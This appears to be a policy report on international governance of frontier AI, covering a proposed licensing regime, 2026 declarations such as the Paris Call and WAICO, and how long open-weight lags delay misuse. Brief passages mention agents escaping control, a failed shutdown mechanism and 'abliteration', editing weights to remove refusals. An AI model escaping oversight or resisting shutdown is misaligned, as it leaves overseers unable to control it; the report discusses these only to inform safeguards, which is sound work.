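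The stricter version addresses a common weakness of treaties. A member that punishes a rule-breaker loses some trade, while every member benefits, so each prefers to leave the punishment to others. If members lose their certificates for doing nothing, enforcement becomes the easier choice. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study which found that most treaties fail to achieve their aims, but that those with a trade component do considerably better.

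It also makes the agreement more fragile. If one or two large markets left, the remaining members would lose much of their reason to keep punishing outsiders, and more might leave. Trager and colleagues accept this risk and suggest that a few states could start with a weaker version. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that agreement among a few major players could be enough to begin.

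In aviation, for example, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum standards and audits states, but does not license pilots or aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately assesses whether foreign governments meet ICAO's standards, and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if its government doesn't. In May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico, whose airlines then couldn't add US routes until the rating was restored in September 2023. China uses the same standards to decide whether to accept foreign crew licences.

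The Financial Action Task Force judges how well countries fight money laundering. It checks 11 outcomes as well as the wording of their laws, and puts weak performers on a "grey" or "black" list. Pakistan was on the grey list from June 2018 to October 2022, and left after completing 34 required actions. No treaty backs the task force, but its lists matter because banks are warier of doing business with listed countries.

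An AI organisation would have less leverage than its counterparts in aviation and finance. A foreign aircraft has to land at an airport that the host country controls, and an international payment usually passes through a bank that can refuse it. But anybody can download a model's weights without going through a similar control. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, and expect export controls would have to change.

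Leaving inspections to national regulators protects trade secrets, since international inspectors could carry one company's methods to another country. The organisation would still need some of those secrets to write good standards. Trager and colleagues gave 10^24 operations as an example of a threshold for licensing models and expected it to change as training methods improved. The organisation could hardly track those improvements without information from inside the companies.

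The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faced a similar problem with national intelligence. It let governments brief its director general and a few staff privately, and restricted who else could see the material. An AI organisation could copy this, although Trager and colleagues expect that governments would still withhold some of the information it needed.

Powerful states also have to want to join. The IAEA reserves board seats for the ten countries with the most advanced nuclear technology, and an AI organisation could do the same for the countries with the most advanced AI. This would give the United States and China a strong say, but countries that only use AI would want protection too. One possible model for balancing these interests is the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for timber and divides its votes equally among environmental, social and economic groups.

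The proposal's biggest difficulty would be the United States staying out. Members would then have to either ban products that use Claude, GPT or Gemini, which would hurt their own economies, or make an exception for the models that matter most. They could avoid this choice by letting a company from an uncertified state qualify on its own if it met a member's rules and accepted that member's inspections. EU law already applies in roughly this way to American companies that offer models in Europe.

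### What governments want

On September 22, 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission published a joint call for tighter control of frontier models. They want companies to test models before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region can get trusted evaluations.

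The signatories also ask UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance, and bring states together when AI abilities crossed agreed thresholds. As Stanciuc reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), the signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Spain, Australia and Singapore, but not those of the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan or India. Most frontier AI companies are therefore based in countries that did not sign.

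On the same day, President Trump rejected international control of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). A week later he announced an alternative, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority, bring in outside assessors, and have an independent board committee review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

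TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* points out that companies can apparently choose their own assessors and keep the findings private. Trump also promised a board to oversee AI safety but did not name its members. The White House has since set a December 31 deadline for hiring auditors. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the commitment as a step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves important questions unanswered.

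The United States is more open to cooperation than Trump's words suggest. His government rejects a body that could give American companies orders, but it belongs to NAAIMES and has agreed with China to set up a channel for incidents. Other countries can therefore still work with the United States on measurement, though not currently on enforcement.

The UK did not sign the September call, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency. The UK plans to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The G20 has the advantage of including the United States, China, India and the EU, but it has no inspectors and can't penalise anyone. Its members also wrote different rules for derivatives despite having agreed on common aims.

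China wants an organisation that any country can join. On July 16, 2026, it and 28 other countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Its stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. President Xi Jinping called it an answer to the Global South, mainly poorer countries that fear being left behind, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

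Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, explain WAICO's appeal. They found that Western-led bodies mostly choose members by region or shared values and concentrate on rights and safety; WAICO's design has no test of political values and puts development first. Of the eight Western or like-minded bodies and agreements they examined, six scored zero for attention to the gap between rich and poor countries.

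Before the July agreement, WAICO was only a proposal, with no defined budget or decision rules. The agreement gives it founding members, but neither Xinhua report mentions thresholds or tests for dangerous models. WAICO could become a rival keeper of standards, though for now it mostly offers countries a place to discuss them.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and told the Shanghai conference the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". In November he called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His deadline falls in the same year as Britain's G20 presidency, so governments could use one set of negotiations for both. A year is probably enough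 to agree on a structure and a first list of risks, but not to set up a body that can carry out inspections.

### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, President Macron hosted a meeting at which governments and companies agreed on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They made three main commitments:

- **Common evaluation:** to create a shared framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including cyber attack, biological and other weapons, and loss of control. They would publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and set up a public collection of tests and results.
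- **Responsibility:** to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation. Developers would disclose known risks and be able to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use.
- **Information sharing:** to report serious incidents and early warning signs, use compatible categories for them, and give whistleblowers a safe channel.

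The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the following day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese firm Sakana AI, leaving nine companies.

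The Dutch list is the better guide to the current count, because the Canadian page warns that its list is still being updated. The Canadian text also lacks a reference to "verification" that appears in both the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the French hosts. That puts the count at nine states. Nine companies are certain: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Neither government explains whether Sakana AI withdrew or was left out by mistake.

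The French safety group CeSIA complains that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that it sets no shared risk limits and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, although the US treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

The wording supports CeSIA's complaint. Developers promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. A company that has never given an independent evaluator access to its models could argue that it is keeping that promise. The promise to comply with national standards is firmer, but it has little effect in a country whose authorities haven't set any. There are also no deadlines or penalties.

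The shutdown promise is more useful because an outsider could test it. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September, so a regulator could reasonably ask every signatory to demonstrate one that works. The commitment on incidents also gives governments a mandate to agree on a severity scale and a common form, which they could do within months.

Common standards also have more support than either list suggests. At least seven of NAAIMES's ten members have signed the Paris Call or the September statement: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore and the UK. They already test models together and could adopt a common minimum standard without waiting for a new treaty.

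### How much time a partial agreement buys

Even if all the signatories kept their promises, people could still use models made by non-signatories. This matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the gap on general benchmarks at about three months by December 3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer gap for hacking.

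UK AISI's tests also support this. In July, the best open-weight model it had tested did not get as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model then five months old.

If governments restricted only closed models, they would delay public access to a dangerous ability by roughly these amounts. Anterola and colleagues' cyber estimates for a model like Mythos Preview suggest what the delay is worth. The table applies their yearly figures for public access ($67.9 billion), vetted access ($0.32 billion) and downloadable weights ($135.8 billion) to the first year after a company finishes such a model. It assumes that an open-weight equivalent appears after the measured lag and that attackers switch to it immediately.

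| When an open-weight equivalent appears | Harm if the closed model is public | Harm if it is restricted to vetted users | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 months | $118.8 billion | $101.9 billion | 14% |
| After 6.5 months | $99.0 billion | $62.4 billion | 37% |
| Not within the year | $67.9 billion | $0.3 billion | More than 99% |

The dollar figures are based on guesses, so the percentages are more informative. Restricting closed models would avoid about a third of the first year's harm at the current cyber lag, but only about a seventh if that lag shrank to match the general lag.

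The delay is more useful if defenders spend it fixing vulnerable systems. If organisations fixed half of their remaining vulnerable systems every two months, they would fix about 65% in three months and 89% in six and a half. Governments should give defenders access to a model as soon as it crosses the threshold, because each week they wait leaves defenders less time.

A few months' delay helps less against biological misuse than against cyber attack. Nobody can patch human bodies the way they patch software, and a law requiring DNA suppliers to screen their customers usually takes longer than three months to pass. Epoch's figure also covers only cyber attack, so regulators don't know whether the lag for biological misuse is shorter or longer.

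Restrictions on closed models don't directly help prevent loss of control, because a developer outside the agreement can lose control of its own model. But if the leading companies publish how their agents escaped, developers a few months behind have time to fix the same weaknesses before their own agents are capable of finding them.

The delay would last only as long as the best developer outside the agreement needs to catch up. According to Raschka, the leading open-weight model is China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the closed frontier, while the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind. If only the United States restricted open weights, the delay would still be about three months. If only China did, it would be about six, unless a third country had a better model than Ergo.

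The Paris Call shows how difficult this will be. Its signatories acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. But neither Amazon nor the Chinese developer of Kimi has signed.

Members that slow their own companies down could also lose their lead over outsiders. Suppose closed models improve at half the normal speed while open-weight developers continue at full speed. A three-month lead would disappear after six months, and a lead of six and a half months after thirteen. Outsiders might slow down too, because some learn from the leading models' published methods and outputs. For the same reason, restricting access to a new closed model could lengthen the lead, unless somebody steals its weights.

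These calculations do not support a general ban on open-weight models. Most of these models are far from the frontier, and researchers and small companies depend on them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore covers only those that approach or match the frontier in dangerous abilities. For these few, a common minimum standard could require developers to offer the model as a closed service for several months before releasing the weights, because a release cannot be reversed. This would delay developers, but if serious misuse appeared in that time, they could still withhold the weights.

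*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explores a more ambitious solution, in which an international body with powers like the IAEA's would use features built into AI chips to check whether developers were following agreed rules. Because the chip would run the check locally, a country would not have to reveal its secrets. The system could cover developers whose governments dislike foreign inspectors, but the countries that make and buy the chips would have to agree to it first. Diplomacy is also much slower than AI development, and the industry could gain too much influence over the body.

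### Reasons to join

Since the delay is short, members need to bring in outsiders, and market access is the strongest incentive they can offer. Suppose a company earns a 20% profit margin on AI services and would spend $30 million a year to meet the common floor. If it sells $500 million a year in member countries, it earns $100 million there and has a good reason to comply. If it sells $100 million, it earns $20 million and would do better to leave. A group that includes the EU, Japan and the UK could persuade most large companies, but a few small states could not.

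Restricting market access puts less pressure on a developer that gives its model away. Members could still forbid cloud companies from hosting models that do not meet the minimum standards. That would affect the many businesses that rent a hosted copy, and hurt a developer that hopes to earn money from those businesses. But criminals could still run the model on their own computers.

**Procurement** may be easier to arrange, because a government can often set conditions for its own purchases without a new law. If ten governments each spent $300 million a year on AI services and bought only from companies that met the common minimum standard, only those companies could compete for the $3 billion a year. This could influence American companies even while their government refuses to join. The governments would have to avoid making exceptions when the best product came from a company that didn't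 meet the standard.

**Shared testing** is the best offer to smaller states. A laboratory that can test frontier models might cost $50 million a year, more than many countries can afford, but ten of them could share one for $5 million each. Trager and colleagues would let a state ask their proposed organisation to monitor its companies directly, while the state kept the power to punish them. When ICAO found serious safety problems in the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff.

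Such help would also answer WAICO's strongest argument, that rich countries write rules for a technology the rest of the world can't afford. A country could belong to both organisations, and a government that joined WAICO for access to AI might still want NAAIMES's tests before allowing its hospitals to use a model.

Members should share warnings and fixes for software flaws with every country. Withholding them from a non-member would put pressure on its government, but attackers could use that country's unprotected computers against everyone else. Members can safely keep votes on the standard and priority in the shared laboratory for themselves.
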